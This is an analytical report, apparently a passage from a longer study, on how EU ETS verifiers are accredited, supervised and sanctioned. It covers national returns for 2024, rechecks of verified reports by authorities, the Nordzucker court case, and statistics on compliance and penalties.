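6. The accreditation body tells country B what it did, and warns any other country where the verifier works.

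If each step succeeded 80% of the time (an invented figure), only about 26% of such mistakes would get through all six. The first three steps are the same for a domestic verifier, but the last three are harder across a border because the officials are less likely to know each other and may not share a language.

Information was also shared poorly in the other direction. Six countries depended entirely on verifiers accredited abroad, because they had no accreditation body for the EU ETS or theirs had not yet accredited any verifiers. None of the six had received a work programme from another country, and only one had received a management report. At least two did not know that they were entitled to work programmes. Five accreditation bodies told Larkin and colleagues that they had sent their work programmes abroad, but not all the countries concerned reported receiving them.

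Warnings about sanctions against a verifier depended partly on that verifier. One accreditation body said it reported problems only to countries where it had been told its verifiers were active. It would normally learn this from the verifiers' notifications, which were often late or vague. A verifier that failed to mention a foreign client could therefore keep that client's authority from being warned. When an accreditation body suspended the verifier that had avoided observation, the national authority and at least one other country were told. Anyone else would have had to look up the verifier in the accreditation body's online database.

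The consultants recommended that accreditation bodies inform every country of every sanction and also send their management reports abroad. This would remove the need to know where a verifier works, but many countries would receive information they do not need.

The consultants found no sign that verifiers were using cross-border accreditation to seek out the country that supervised them least. No verifier appeared to have applied abroad when its own country had an accreditation body. The only difference the consultants found between countries in the quality of accreditation procedures was how strictly the bodies checked certain requirements, such as the hours planned.

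Country B must still trust country A's accreditation body, which it does not supervise. The main safeguard is peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies examine each other. European Accreditation, their association, worked on introducing peer evaluation for the EU ETS between 2013 and 2015, partly with a grant from the Commission. Governments must also monitor their own accreditation bodies, but six of the 27 countries that had one could not confirm that they did so adequately. These six relied on the accreditation body's own reports, on peer evaluation or on another ministry.

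### How far to trust the answers

The respondents were mostly judging their own work, and they knew that the consultants would report to the Commission, which could follow up any breach of the rules. The consultants tried to word their questions so that people would answer honestly without concluding that breaches were acceptable. They also made sure that none of them interviewed an authority they were working for on related matters, but the respondents still had an interest in appearing competent.

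Authorities' admissions that they have no review procedure, or have not reported a problem they found, are fairly credible because they gain nothing by making them, and the true numbers may be higher. Their statements that they cooperate effectively with the accreditation body are weaker evidence, because an authority would probably say this whether or not it was true.

The method worked best where Larkin and colleagues could compare two accounts of the same event. Some accreditation bodies said they had sent work programmes that the intended recipients did not report receiving. Authorities mentioned skipped site visits in countries that the verifiers interviewed did not mention. If the consultants had spoken only to verifiers, they might not have heard about the skipped visits.

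The case files could not provide this kind of check on accuracy. Five files are too few to say much about any one country. If 5% of a country's reports contained a material misstatement, a random sample of five would miss them all 77% of the time. At that rate, the 150 files would very probably include several, but a reviewer would have to recognise them from documents that the verifier had already found satisfactory.

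Some of the counts also differ between the chapters and the executive summary, by as many as four countries. The counts are good enough to show whether a practice is common or rare, but a difference of two or three countries in a later review would be weak evidence of a real change.

### What followed the review

At a conference in Brussels in November 2015, officials discussed the findings of a review of that year's emissions and verification reports, as well as the recommendations that verifiers had made to operators. The European Commission's (2015) summary of the event also lists a presentation on the exchange of information between accreditation bodies and authorities. The summary gives no results for any of these topics, so it does not show whether verifiers had become better at classifying their findings or authorities quicker to report problems.

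The Commission also assessed countries' compliance and followed up possible breaches with them bilaterally, according to SQ Consult's *Supporting the Commission and Member States on EU ETS MRVA* (2015), a note by one of the consultancies involved. Such talks may correct a fault faster than a published report would, but they leave outsiders with less evidence of whether it has been corrected.

Larkin and colleagues had also suggested that the Commission write guidance on inspections. At the time, 14 countries were carrying out inspections specifically for the EU ETS, and another 14 were doing so as part of inspections for other permits. The Commission has since issued guidance that describes inspections as accepted best practice but confirms that EU ETS law does not require them.

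The Commission does not appear to have published a later review that repeats the 2014 questions and gives comparable counts. It is therefore unclear whether the eight countries that had found problems with verifiers later reported them, or whether authorities that rely on foreign accreditation bodies now receive the information they were missing.

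## Complaints, non-conformities and accreditation sanctions in the national returns

The 2014 interviews were a one-off, but countries report some figures on verifiers to the European Commission every year. Article 21 of the ETS Directive requires these returns, which include complaints about verifiers, verifiers' breaches of the rules and sanctions against them. The numbers are small and come from a few countries, probably because countries differ in how they look for problems and count them.

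### What countries report

Each country reports how many verifiers its accreditation body has accredited and how many verifiers with a foreign accreditation worked on its territory. It also reports the number of complaints about verifiers, the number of verifier non-conformities (breaches by the verifier, not the operator) that came up when authorities and accreditation bodies exchanged information, and how many of each have been resolved. The return also covers how many accreditations the accreditation body suspended, withdrew or narrowed.

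The returns also cover virtual site visits. In 2024, authorities in 12 countries let verifiers replace a site visit with a virtual one at 27 installations and 46 aircraft operators because of exceptional circumstances, according to the European Commission's report *on the functioning of the European carbon market in 2024* (2025).

Like the 2014 interviews, the returns are self-reports, so even a country that supervises its verifiers poorly reports on its own supervision. The returns are less informative in one respect, because an interviewer could ask an authority why it had held back a finding, whereas the published returns contain only a number.

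Complaints and non-conformities also measure different things. A non-conformity in the returns normally starts when a competent authority reads a verified report and sees that the verifier broke a rule. Anyone with an interest in the matter, including the operator, can make a complaint. If the operator of the hypothetical cement works complained that its verifier insisted on extra tests and charged for them, that complaint would count as much as one from an authority that found a fuel missing from a verified report. A rise in complaints could therefore mean that verifiers have become either worse or stricter.

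### The ladder of sanctions

The AVR gives accreditation bodies a series of measures of increasing severity.

| Measure | When the accreditation body takes it | Effect on the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | The verifier has broken a rule, but not seriously or persistently | It must fix the fault and keeps its accreditation |
| Reduced scope | Serious breach, persistent and repeated failures, or breach of the accreditation body's own terms | It may no longer verify certain activities |
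| Suspension | The same grounds as for reduced scope | It may not issue verification reports until the body lifts the suspension |
| Withdrawal | The verifier did not remedy the cause of a suspension, its managers or staff committed fraud, or it deliberately gave false information or concealed information | It loses its accreditation |

In the returns, only suspension, withdrawal and reduced scope of accreditation count as sanctions. The accreditation body can choose between suspension and reduced scope for serious breaches, and it may also impose sanctions for lesser ones. A verifier that fails at refineries but does competent work at cement works might lose its accreditation only for refineries. Verifiers can appeal against a sanction, and they can also request any of the three measures, for instance to leave a line of business.

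A suspension takes effect when the accreditation body notifies the verifier. It does not by itself undo reports the verifier has already signed, but it can cause serious trouble for clients whose reports are still open. If an accreditation body suspends the cement works' verifier in February, the operator has to find another that is accredited for cement and has time during the busiest months of the year. The new verifier must do its own risk analysis and checks before 31 March. If the operator misses the deadline, the competent authority estimates its emissions conservatively, to avoid understating them. The operator may then have to surrender more allowances than it otherwise would, even though its verifier was at fault.

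The small number of verifiers gives accreditation bodies a reason to avoid suspensions. There were about 93 installations for each accredited verifier in 2024, so a suspension in winter could leave dozens of operators without a verifier. Of the 23 countries that had accredited any verifiers for installations, 13 had three or fewer. Austria, Belgium, Latvia, the Netherlands and Slovenia had two each, so suspending one would remove half of the country's own verifiers. Verifiers from abroad could take over some of the clients, if they had time. Reducing the scope of a verifier's accreditation, or asking for a correction and waiting until April, would cause much less disruption. The returns do not show whether accreditation bodies reason this way.

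The Commission revised the AVR in June 2025. Its stated purposes cover what verifiers must check, such as captured CO2, alternative aviation fuels and aviation's non-CO2 effects, and how to simplify some of those checks, but not sanctions.

### The figures for 2024

The European Commission published the following totals for installations and aviation.

| Item | Total | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers accredited for installations | 94 | 23 countries, including Germany (17), Poland (8), Greece (6) and Spain (6) |
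| Verifiers accredited for aviation | 17 | 9 countries, including Germany (5) |
| Active foreign verifiers, installations | 58 | 25 countries, including Sweden (8) and Ireland (5) |
| Active foreign verifiers, aviation | 36 | 22 countries, including Malta (4) |
| Complaints about verifiers | 45 | Spain (21), Denmark (14), Germany (8), Romania (2) |
| Of these, resolved | 45 | All four countries |
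| Older complaints resolved since the last return | 36 | Denmark |
| Verifier non-conformities | 50 | Croatia (23), Finland (17), Bulgaria (6), Ireland (2), Norway (2) |
| Of these, resolved | 37 | All except 13 in Finland |
| Older non-conformities resolved since the last return | 23 | Finland (20), Bulgaria (3) |
| Suspensions | 1 | Romania |
| Withdrawals | 0 | |
| Reductions of scope | 2 | Denmark, France |

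The figures for foreign verifiers are sums of national counts, so a German verifier that worked in Sweden, Ireland and Luxembourg would appear in them three times. It would also be counted among the 94, so the rows cannot be added together. The Commission's separate figures for shipping show 22 active verifiers in 2024 and no suspensions or withdrawals.

Three sanctions among 94 verifiers is a rate of about 3% a year. The published figures don't show whether the sanctions concerned installations or aviation, and the same firm may be accredited for both. If none of the 17 aviation verifiers was also among the 94, there were 111 verifiers and the rate was 2.7%. The count may also exclude individuals whom Germany certifies, because it covers verifiers accredited by a national accreditation body.

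Two other uncertainties matter more than the choice of denominator. The Danish and French verifiers may have asked for their scope to be reduced, in which case the Romanian suspension was the only real penalty and the rate was about 1%. Three cases are also so few that they are compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from about 0.7% to 9% a year.

The rate is also weak evidence about emissions reports. Operators of installations file about 2,900 reports for every sanction. If 1% of all reports contained a material misstatement that the verifier had missed, there would be 87 such reports a year, compared with three sanctions. That gap would not necessarily mean that accreditation bodies were lenient, because a careful verifier can miss an error without breaking a rule.

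The European Commission reported similar figures for 2023, with no suspensions, no withdrawals and two reductions of scope. The increase from two sanctions in 2023 to three in 2024 is not statistically meaningful. If the true average were 2.5 a year, almost half of all years would have three or more. There was also at least one earlier suspension, which Larkin and colleagues described in their review of 2013/14. InfoEUROPA's *Mercado europeo del carbono en 2025* (2026), a notice from the University of Valencia's European documentation centre, dates the Commission's report on 2025 to 9 November 2026, so 2024 is no longer the latest year on record.

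### Counts that do not fit together

Croatia has three accredited verifiers for installations and reported 23 verifier non-conformities, while Germany has 17 and reported none. These figures are unlikely to measure the quality of verifiers, because they would then mean that Croatian and Finnish verifiers are much worse than German ones.

Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland and Norway accredit 13 of the system's 94 verifiers for installations and reported 48 non-conformities, or 3.7 per verifier. The other 19 countries that accredit verifiers reported none for the remaining 81. At the same rate, they would have reported about 300. Some of the difference may come from how well the verifiers followed the rules, but it is hard to believe that none of those 81 broke a rule all year.

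Countries may also count non-conformities differently. If a verifier leaves the same section blank in 20 reports, that could count as one non-conformity or 20. Croatia's 23 could be mostly one repeated mistake of this kind.

No country reported both complaints and non-conformities. If four countries out of 30 had complaints, five had non-conformities and the two were unrelated, there would be no overlap about 46% of the time. But they should be related, because the AVR requires an accreditation body to treat an authority's evidence of a breach as a complaint. Croatia and Finland reported 40 non-conformities between them and no complaints. Either most of the verifiers at fault held foreign accreditations, so the complaints went to accreditation bodies abroad, or the countries entered each case in only one of the two categories, as the form may instruct them to do. If they used only one category,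 readers have to add the two rows to count objections to verifiers' work, and still cannot separate authorities' objections from operators'.

Ireland reported two non-conformities but has no accredited verifiers of its own, so they presumably concerned verifiers accredited elsewhere, and any sanction would appear in another country's return. The figures therefore cannot show how many non-conformities led to a sanction, even though all three sanctions in 2024 came from countries that reported no non-conformities. Of these countries, Denmark and Romania had received complaints, but France had not reported any before its accreditation body narrowed a verifier's scope. The French body may have found a problem during its own supervision, or the verifier may have requested the change.

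Some data are missing or doubtful. Italy, which earned more from auctioning allowances in 2024 than any country except Germany and Poland, does not appear in the rows on verifiers. It had 23 approved verifiers in phase II, so the total of 94 verifiers is probably too low. Cyprus had not filed its 2024 return by late October 2025, so the Commission used the country's 2023 figures. Liechtenstein had no active operators in 2024, yet the Commission's table lists an active foreign verifier for installations there.

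### Why there are so few sanctions

The European Commission describes verifiers' compliance with the AVR as high and then gives the number of sanctions. It draws the same conclusion about verifiers in shipping, where companies had just reported under the EU ETS for the first time. It cites no other evidence on verifiers' compliance in either passage. The low number of sanctions supports the Commission's conclusion only to the extent that authorities and accreditation bodies would have noticed poor verification.

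Fifteen authorities, counting Northern Ireland's, said in their returns that they had analysed at least 95% of installations' emissions reports in detail. Four of the five countries that reported verifier non-conformities (Croatia, Finland, Ireland and Norway) are in this group. The fifth, Bulgaria, analysed 10%. Germany, which reported no non-conformities, analysed 27%. This is what one would expect if authorities found more problems with verifiers when they read more reports, and it would explain the contrast between Croatia and Germany better than a difference in verification quality would.

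The pattern is suggestive but weak. If detailed reading had no effect, at least four of the five countries would still fall in that half of the system by chance about one time in six. Countries may also mean different things by "in detail". Of the 15 authorities that read nearly everything, 11 reported no non-conformities. This is mild evidence that verifiers there did good work, or at least made no mistakes that were visible in the reports.

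Problems that authorities settle informally would not appear in the returns. An official who notices that a verifier has left out a section may telephone and ask for a corrected report, which is often sensible because it takes an hour instead of several months. If authorities are still as reluctant to complain formally as some were in 2014, the returns contain mainly cases too serious to settle by telephone, plus minor ones from countries that record everything. A country's 23 non-conformities might then reflect conscientious recording by its officials rather than poor work by its verifiers.

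Countries usually report that they have resolved recorded problems. They resolved all 45 complaints and 37 of the 50 non-conformities from 2024, as well as 59 older cases. "Resolved" could mean that the accreditation body made the verifier retrain its staff, accepted an apology or dismissed the complaint. Finland seems to work more slowly. It closed 20 older non-conformities but only four of its 17 new ones, perhaps because its accreditation body insists on seeing evidence of improvement or has a backlog.

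Lenient supervision is harder to establish from these figures, but Croatia's come closest to showing whether it occurred. Croatia had three accredited verifiers for installations and none for aviation, and at most two foreign verifiers were active there. If its 23 non-conformities concerned only these five verifiers, at least one verifier had five or more in a single year. Croatia reported no suspensions or reductions in the scope of accreditation. That would look lenient if the five failures were separate and substantial, but not if the verifier had misunderstood one box on a form and corrected the error when told. Croatia reported that all 23 were resolved, which fits the milder interpretation slightly better.

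The returns are therefore good evidence that countries count differently and some evidence that detection varies between them. They are weak evidence of whether a country has good verifiers or a lenient accreditation body, because the published figures omit how serious each non-conformity was and how often the same verifier repeated it.

### What the public can see

The Commission does not name the Romanian verifier or explain why its accreditation body suspended it. The same is true of the Danish and French verifiers. The published returns also omit the activities that they may no longer verify, so a reader cannot tell whether the problem concerned a few small ceramics plants or a country's largest refineries.

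The suspension described in the 2013/14 review is more informative, although Larkin and colleagues did not name that verifier either. The accreditation body suspended it for avoiding observation, not for approving an incorrect report. If the Romanian suspension had a similar reason, the 2024 sanctions would include no known case of a verifier losing its accreditation over an inaccurate emissions total.

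Accreditation bodies must keep a database of their verifiers that includes any sanctions against them. This helps an operator check a particular verifier before hiring it. The database is less useful to a researcher who wants to know why accreditation bodies impose sanctions, because the entries need not describe what went wrong.

People can also ask a competent authority for documents, since EU law gives the public a right of access to environmental information that authorities hold. They may receive an emissions report and its verification report, possibly without details the operator considers commercially sensitive. The internal file normally stays with the verifier, a private firm, unless an authority asks for it.

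Outsiders therefore have the least access to the documents that are most useful for judging quality. A journalist or an environmental group reading only the statements of the French verifiers who left out their findings in phase II could not have known whether a plant had no problems or the verifier had not reported them. Greater access could expose production data that competitors could use, and operators might tell their verifier less if they expected outsiders to read its notes. Both objections apply less to publishing the reason for a sanction.

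### Verifiers for imported goods

The EU has also begun to use accredited verifiers outside its territory. The Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) puts a carbon cost on certain imported goods based on the emissions from producing them. Verifiers will check the emissions reports of foreign plants whose goods enter the EU from 1 January 2026. The European Commission (2026) published guidance for these verifiers and for accreditation bodies on 24 August 2026.

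National accreditation bodies again supervise the verifiers. The guidance sets requirements for accreditation and continuing surveillance, according to The Brussels Times' *EU prepares for stricter carbon checks on imports with new guidance* (2026). The regulation that created the mechanism also provides for the withdrawal of accreditation and for accreditation bodies to evaluate each other, as they do in the EU ETS.

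Information could be shared faster under CBAM than in the EU ETS, because verifiers can obtain access to a central CBAM Registry from 1 September 2026. A separate procedure sets out the roles of the verifier, the accreditation body, the national authority and the Commission in arranging this access. If an accreditation body promptly records a suspension in the registry, every authority could see it at once, even if the accreditation body did not know where the verifier worked.

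Detection is likely to be harder outside the EU, however. In the EU ETS, the competent authority approves a cement works' monitoring plan and can send an inspector to the plant. It can do neither for a cement works outside the EU, so it depends more on the verifier's report and on the accreditation body that supervises the verifier from another continent.

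## What national authorities find when they recheck verified reports

Countries also report in their yearly returns how closely competent authorities examined emissions reports that verifiers had already passed. A recheck tests verification more directly than a complaint or a sanction does, because a second examiner looks at the same report. Its value depends on what the examiner compares the report with. Countries publish much more about how they do these checks than about the results.

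### From a blank section to a missing fuel

The returns list five kinds of desk check and, separately, site inspections. The table shows what each might catch or miss at the hypothetical cement works, and how many countries told the European Commission that they used it on installations in 2024. The numbers in brackets show how many countries applied the check to every report. "Allocation data" are the production figures that operators report to receive some of their allowances free.

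| Check | Error it could catch | Error it would probably miss | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness and internal consistency | A blank section, or a total that doesn't match its parts | A figure that is wrong but consistent | 27 (25) |
| Consistency with the monitoring plan | A fuel that is in the plan but not in the report | A fuel missing from both | 27 (21) |
| Comparison with allocation data | Emissions that fall while production rises | An error too small to stand out | 23 (19) |
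| Comparison with other data | Less fuel in the report than a supplier delivered | An error in something that nobody else records | 18 (12) |
| Detailed analysis | A conversion factor that does not suit the fuel | A scale that reads too low | 24 (14) |
| Site inspection | A fuel tank that appears in no document | An error in records the inspector doesn't sample | 18 (not published) |

The simplest checks take little effort once operators file electronically. DEHSt requires verifiers to take part in its electronic procedure. The Dutch Emissions Authority (NEa) has a portal that runs administrative checks while operators upload their production data, according to *Jaarafsluiting 2024* (2025), its slides from an information meeting for operators. The low effort may explain why almost every country that gave figures checks all reports for completeness.

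Comparing reports with outside data is a stronger check, because an operator that leaves out a fuel can leave it out of all its own documents. In the 2014 interviews, only three authorities reported using other sources, such as inspection data. For 2024, eighteen countries reported some comparison with other data. That looks like a large improvement, although the two figures may not measure the same thing.

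According to an explanatory note in the Staatscourant (2024), the Dutch government gazette, the Dutch Emissions Authority (NEa) needs information from outside the reporting company to check reported fuel quantities. The note therefore provides for data from energy network operators. It appears to concern fuel suppliers in ETS2, a separate carbon market for buildings, road transport and some other sectors.

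ETS2 could nevertheless improve the checks on installations. NEa now asks installations who their fuel suppliers are and how much fuel each one delivers, so that no fuel is counted in both systems. The operator's verifier did not have to check this information for 2024, but must do so from the 2025 reports onwards, and NEa will enforce the requirements for it. If the cement works reported 10,000 tonnes of a fuel and its suppliers reported delivering 12,000, the authority would see a discrepancy that it could not find by comparing the operator's own documents.

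### From 5% to 100%

Countries differ most in the share of reports they analyse in detail. In 2024, this share was 5% of installation reports in Sweden, 10% in Belgium and Bulgaria, 20% in Austria, 27% in Germany, 30% in France, 45% in Czechia, 50% in Greece and 72% in Denmark. Ireland reported 95%, and 14 authorities reported 100%. Most of these 14 oversee small systems, but they include Poland and the Netherlands.

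Hungary, Latvia and Slovenia gave no figure for detailed analysis, and Spain, Italy and Romania gave none for any desk check of installations. The desk-check figures for installations therefore leave out Spain and Italy, two of the largest systems in Europe. A missing figure does not necessarily mean that nobody checked, since Spain and Romania reported site inspections of installations, and Spain and Italy said they analysed every aircraft operator's report in detail.

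The share of reports analysed in detail matters most for errors that persist. Suppose the cement works repeats a mistake every year that only a detailed analysis would reveal, and the authority chooses reports at random. Over ten years, the chance that the authority analyses at least one of the plant's reports is about 40% at the Swedish rate, 65% at the Belgian rate and 96% at the German rate. For an error that occurs in a single year, the chance that the report is analysed is only 5%, 10% or 27% respectively.

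Reading only a small share of reports closely can still be reasonable. Sweden compared every installation report with other data, and if it uses those comparisons to choose the 5% it reads closely, it may find more errors than an authority that skims every report. This argument is harder to make for Belgium, which checked only 37% of reports for completeness and 7% against the monitoring plan.

National authorities are aware of these differences. In its report on how the rules work in practice, *Stand van de Uitvoering 2025/2026* (2026), NEa warns that unequal supervision and enforcement could disadvantage companies in some countries. It adds that specialists may enforce the rules differently from inspectors with many other duties, and proposes a small comparative study. If that study established what each authority means by analysing a report "in detail", the Commission's percentages would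 be much easier to interpret.

### What inspectors add

In *EU ETS Inspections* (2018), a non-binding guidance document, the European Commission says an inspector may visit a plant before the authority approves a monitoring plan, as a routine check that the plan still matches the plant, because of a specific doubt, or to help the authority estimate emissions when the operator has not submitted a verified report.

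The Commission advises inspectors to supplement verifiers' work, not duplicate it. But it says the accreditation system leaves a residual risk of "unduly benevolent verification opinions or superficial verification", for instance because the verifier's fee was unrealistically low. In 2015 it told the Court of Auditors that repeating verifiers' work would be counterproductive. By 2018 it accepted that an authority may have to repeat some of it.

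The guidance recommends following one major fuel from the meter to the annual report. At the cement works, an inspector could look at the scale, read its calibration certificate, watch staff take a fuel sample, visit the laboratory and compare the year's data with the reported total. On a tour from the raw material store to the chimney, the inspector might also notice a fuel that is missing from the plan.

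These checks still cover only a sample of the data. The Commission's model checklist suggests comparing three randomly chosen gas invoices with the operator's spreadsheet. If one of twelve monthly invoices were wrong, the inspector would have a 25% chance of picking it. According to the guidance, routine inspections are expected to be less intensive than verification.

Eighteen countries reported inspecting installations in 2024, and five reported inspecting aircraft operators. Germany and Belgium were not among the 18. A country is counted even if it made only one visit, and the Commission does not publish how many plants inspectors visited or what they found.

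Inspection results would need careful interpretation even if they were published, because the Commission advises authorities to visit risky plants more often. In its example, a country with 150 installations carries out 40 inspections a year. It visits each of its 20 high-risk plants every two years, its 60 medium-risk plants every four years and its 70 low-risk plants every eight years. That leaves six or seven visits a year to follow up specific doubts.

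Suppose 20% of high-risk plants, 5% of medium-risk plants and 1% of low-risk plants have an error, and inspectors always find it. They would report errors at about 8% of the plants they visited routinely, although only about 5% of all plants had one. An authority can correct for this by weighting each group by its size, but outsiders can do so only if the authority publishes the results for each group.

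### Thirty-seven rejected reports

The returns contain one measure of what authorities found, the number of verified reports they rejected. For 2024, they rejected 14 installation reports for non-compliance (ten in France, three in Poland and one in Lithuania) and 23 for other reasons (20 in France, two in Lithuania and one in Belgium). They rejected no aircraft operators' reports.

The 37 rejections amount to about 0.4% of the 8,704 installations, and the 14 for non-compliance to about 0.16%. In each case a verifier had handled the report before the authority refused it, so verification lets some unacceptable reports through. These percentages are minimums because they leave out errors that nobody noticed or that the authority dealt with in another way.

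The formula for recorded errors shows how far the true share could be from the count. The table uses invented probabilities and assumes that all 14 reports rejected for non-compliance contained a material misstatement.

| Chance that the authority detects a material error | Chance that it then rejects the report | Implied number of reports with a material error |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 14 (0.16%) |
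| 50% | 50% | 56 (0.6%) |
| 30% | 50% | 93 (1.1%) |
| 10% | 25% | 560 (6.4%) |

All four rows are consistent with the same 14 rejections, so the returns cannot show whether the system has very few errors or more than 5% of reports are materially wrong.

The assumption behind the table may also make the count too high. An authority could reject a report for breaking a rule that doesn't affect the total, and "other reasons" might include a wrong file or an outdated form. So 0.4% is strictly a minimum for the share of reports that authorities found unacceptable, and the minimum for material misstatements could be lower.

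Rejections also seem to depend heavily on national practice. France accounts for 30 of the 37 rejections, although it analysed only 30% of its reports in detail. Of the 15 authorities that analysed at least 95% of their reports, 13 rejected none. Operators in those countries may have filed better reports, but some of these authorities probably ask for a corrected version or change the figure themselves instead of rejecting the report.

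### What the Dutch authority corrects

The Netherlands is one of those 13, but a country without rejections may still have found errors. In *Afsluiting Emissiehandelsjaar 2023* (2024), slides for an earlier meeting with operators, NEa says that an error in reported data is an infringement and that the operator is responsible for correct reporting. NEa can order the operator to fix the error under threat of a financial penalty, correct the figure itself, or impose a fine. When it corrects the figure, it does not need to reject the report.

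In January 2025 NEa told operators that compliance for 2023 had been high, that nearly all had met their deadlines, and that its corrections to emissions figures were getting smaller. It did not give the number of corrected reports or the tonnes involved. Emissions had fallen by 13.2% in 2023, so the corrections might have become smaller even if operators and verifiers were making mistakes as often as before.

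NEa says it can also correct misstatements that the verifier described but the operator left uncorrected. The number of corrections would therefore include both errors that verifiers missed and errors that they reported, and only the missed errors count against them.

NEa's inspector also described three common infringements, which he presented as faults in operators' quality control. He did not say how often each occurs.

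Some operators had no effective system for preventing errors. Some had not analysed the risks before preparing their production data, some did not have a second person check the work, and some carried out no internal audits or ignored the results. Some listed the verifier as their safeguard against a risk. The verifier is supposed to check the operator's own controls, so an operator that counts verification as one of them has one fewer check on its data. If the operator's controls catch 80% of errors and the verifier catches 80% of the rest, 4% get through, compared with 20% if the operator relies on the verifier alone.

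The second common infringement is that operators don't act on the verifier's remarks, a problem the Court of Auditors had already found in phase II. NEa now tells operators that they must resolve non-conformities, and must carry out recommendations unless the cost is unreasonable.

NEa also advises operators to look critically at the verifier's remarks in advance, because operators will have to act on any that reach the authority. An operator might respond by fixing the fault early, which is presumably what NEa wants, or by pressing the verifier to soften or drop the remark. NEa could not tell from the report which had happened.

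The third type of problem is outdated monitoring plans. Operators had changed how they measured something without updating the plan, or had left in references to procedures and job titles that no longer existed. Many of these faults don't affect reported emissions, but a changed measurement method could, and a verifier who compares the plan with the plant should notice it.

NEa considers compliance in the established sectors largely good and deliberate breaches rare, but it sees installations increasingly using grey areas to avoid the EU ETS or reduce its cost. *Toezicht en handhaving klimaatnormen* (2025), a study by the consultancy CE Delft of how Dutch agencies enforce climate rules, found that the agencies generally take supervision seriously, though it drew on interviews with those agencies.

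Rechecking verified reports is a poor way to find plants that avoid the system, because those plants submit no report. Until 2026, for example, a plant with two 11-megawatt boilers could stay out if one of them burned only biomass, since that boiler did not count towards the 20-megawatt threshold. If the operator also regularly burned oil in that boiler, the plant belonged in the system, but there would have been no report for a verifier to check. NEa therefore looks for missing installations as a separate part of its supervision.

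Biomass claims are also hard to check at plants inside the system. An operator surrenders no allowances for emissions from biomass that meets the EU's sustainability rules. Where those rules apply, each delivery needs a certificate, which a private certifier checks at the end of the year. NEa, writing about long international supply chains for renewable energy, says that its supervision of such certifiers can never be watertight, and that it can report abuses but not correct them itself. If a cement works held valid-looking certificates for unsustainable fuel, all the documents that its verifier and the authority compared would still agree.

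### A sugar refinery's missing 2,673 tonnes

The publications above describe errors in general terms. *Bundesrepublik Deutschland v Nordzucker AG* (2015), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes one error in more detail.

Nordzucker ran a German sugar refinery whose steam generator also dried beet pulp, to sell as livestock feed. For 2005, the company reported 40,288 tonnes of CO2 from the steam generator but left out 2,673 tonnes from drying the pulp. A verifier approved the report, and Nordzucker surrendered allowances for the reported amount on time.

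After the deadline, the German authority found irregularities in how Nordzucker's report attributed fuels. Nordzucker corrected the report and surrendered the 2,673 missing allowances in April 2007. That December, the authority imposed a penalty of €106,920, at the phase I rate of €40 per missing tonne.

The verifier missed an omission equal to 6.6% of the figure for the steam generator. The omission was small relative to the whole market, but if that generator was the refinery's only source, the error would exceed today's 5% materiality threshold for a plant of this size.

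The error also concerned what belonged in the EU ETS, and official advice may have contributed to it. In 2004 the environment ministry had told the sugar industry that drying facilities were outside the system, but that a boiler house connected to a sugar plant was in principle inside it. Nordzucker's steam generator served both the drying facilities and the sugar plant. A verifier could have known exactly how much fuel the generator burned and still accepted the wrong share as covered by the system. The judgment does not explain the verifier's reasoning or find that the company acted in bad faith.

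The case concerns the first year of the EU ETS, so it is weak evidence about verifiers today, but it does show that a public authority can find a material error that a verifier has passed. The error came before the Court only because the authority imposed a penalty and Nordzucker contested it. Court records therefore contain mainly errors that led to disputed penalties, and few that operators corrected without a dispute.

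### Who pays when a verified figure is wrong

A Berlin court annulled the penalty, and a higher court upheld that decision, reasoning that the verified report determined how many allowances Nordzucker owed. The authority appealed again. Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the CJEU whether the automatic penalty for missing allowances applies when an authority discovers an error in a verified report after the surrender deadline.

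The CJEU ruled that an operator does not automatically incur a penalty when a later check finds that its verified report understated emissions. An operator must surrender allowances equal to its verified emissions, and Nordzucker had done so. The judges also considered an automatic penalty disproportionate, because an operator acting in good faith cannot foresee what a later check will reveal.

The CJEU held in *Case C‑203/12* (2013) that an operator that fails to surrender enough allowances on time must pay the full penalty even if it holds the allowances, except in cases of force majeure. A company that reports accurately but misses the deadline can therefore face a harsher automatic penalty than one whose verified report is thousands of tonnes too low.

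In their yearly returns, countries reported imposing the automatic penalty on 31 installations and 11 aircraft operators for 2024. Under the Nordzucker ruling, these should be operators that surrendered too few allowances to cover their verified emissions, so the number of penalties does not measure verification failures.

Under the ruling, operators can still be punished for errors their verifier missed. Authorities may carry out their own checks, and each country must set effective, proportionate and dissuasive penalties for incorrect reports. When deciding whether to punish an operator, and how severely, the authority must consider whether the operator acted in good faith or meant to deceive. NEa's *Interventiebeleid 2024* (2023) takes a similar approach in the Netherlands. NEa starts from a basic measure, then considers how far the operator was to blame and whether the punishment is appropriate.

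This is fair to an operator that made an honest mistake, but it makes deterrence depend on national penalties and on how often authorities find errors. Suppose an operator deliberately hides emissions. If the authority catches it, it must surrender the missing allowances and pay a penalty. Hiding a tonne stops being profitable on average when

penalty per tonne = allowance price × (1 − chance of being caught) ÷ chance of being caught

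At an allowance price of €70 and a 10% chance of being caught, the penalty would have to be €630 a tonne to deter an operator from underreporting its emissions. A €100 penalty would be enough only if the chance were at least 41%. With no penalty, the operator would lose nothing by underreporting, because at worst it would have to surrender the allowances it already owed.

Eight countries, including Sweden and Belgium, told the European Commission that they could go beyond fines and imprison operators of installations. Sweden analysed 5% of its reports in detail and Belgium 10%. A severe penalty can in principle make up for rare checks, but to impose it for fraud, an authority must first find the error and then show that the operator intended it. The verifier's satisfactory opinion may make intent harder to prove, since the operator can cite it as evidence of good faith.

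## Statistical studies and field experiments on verifiers

Researchers can look for patterns across thousands of verified reports, while an authority that rechecks a report learns about one plant at a time. However, the best statistics on the EU ETS cover whether operators surrendered enough allowances, not whether their verified emissions were correct.

### How often operators surrender enough allowances

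In *Policing carbon markets*, Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans (2023) analysed compliance and enforcement at more than 12,000 installations in 31 countries. They took verified emissions, surrendered allowances and compliance codes up to 2020 from the EU Transactions Log, a public database. They gathered information on fines and regulators' powers from national reports and directly from regulators, and also interviewed 11 national regulators.

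According to the official codes, 22% of installations failed to surrender enough allowances in 2005, when many registries and operators were not ready. After that year the average was 1.2%. The legal test is stricter than the codes suggest:

an operator is compliant if its total emissions to date ≤ the sum, over all years, of the smaller of (allowances surrendered, emissions)

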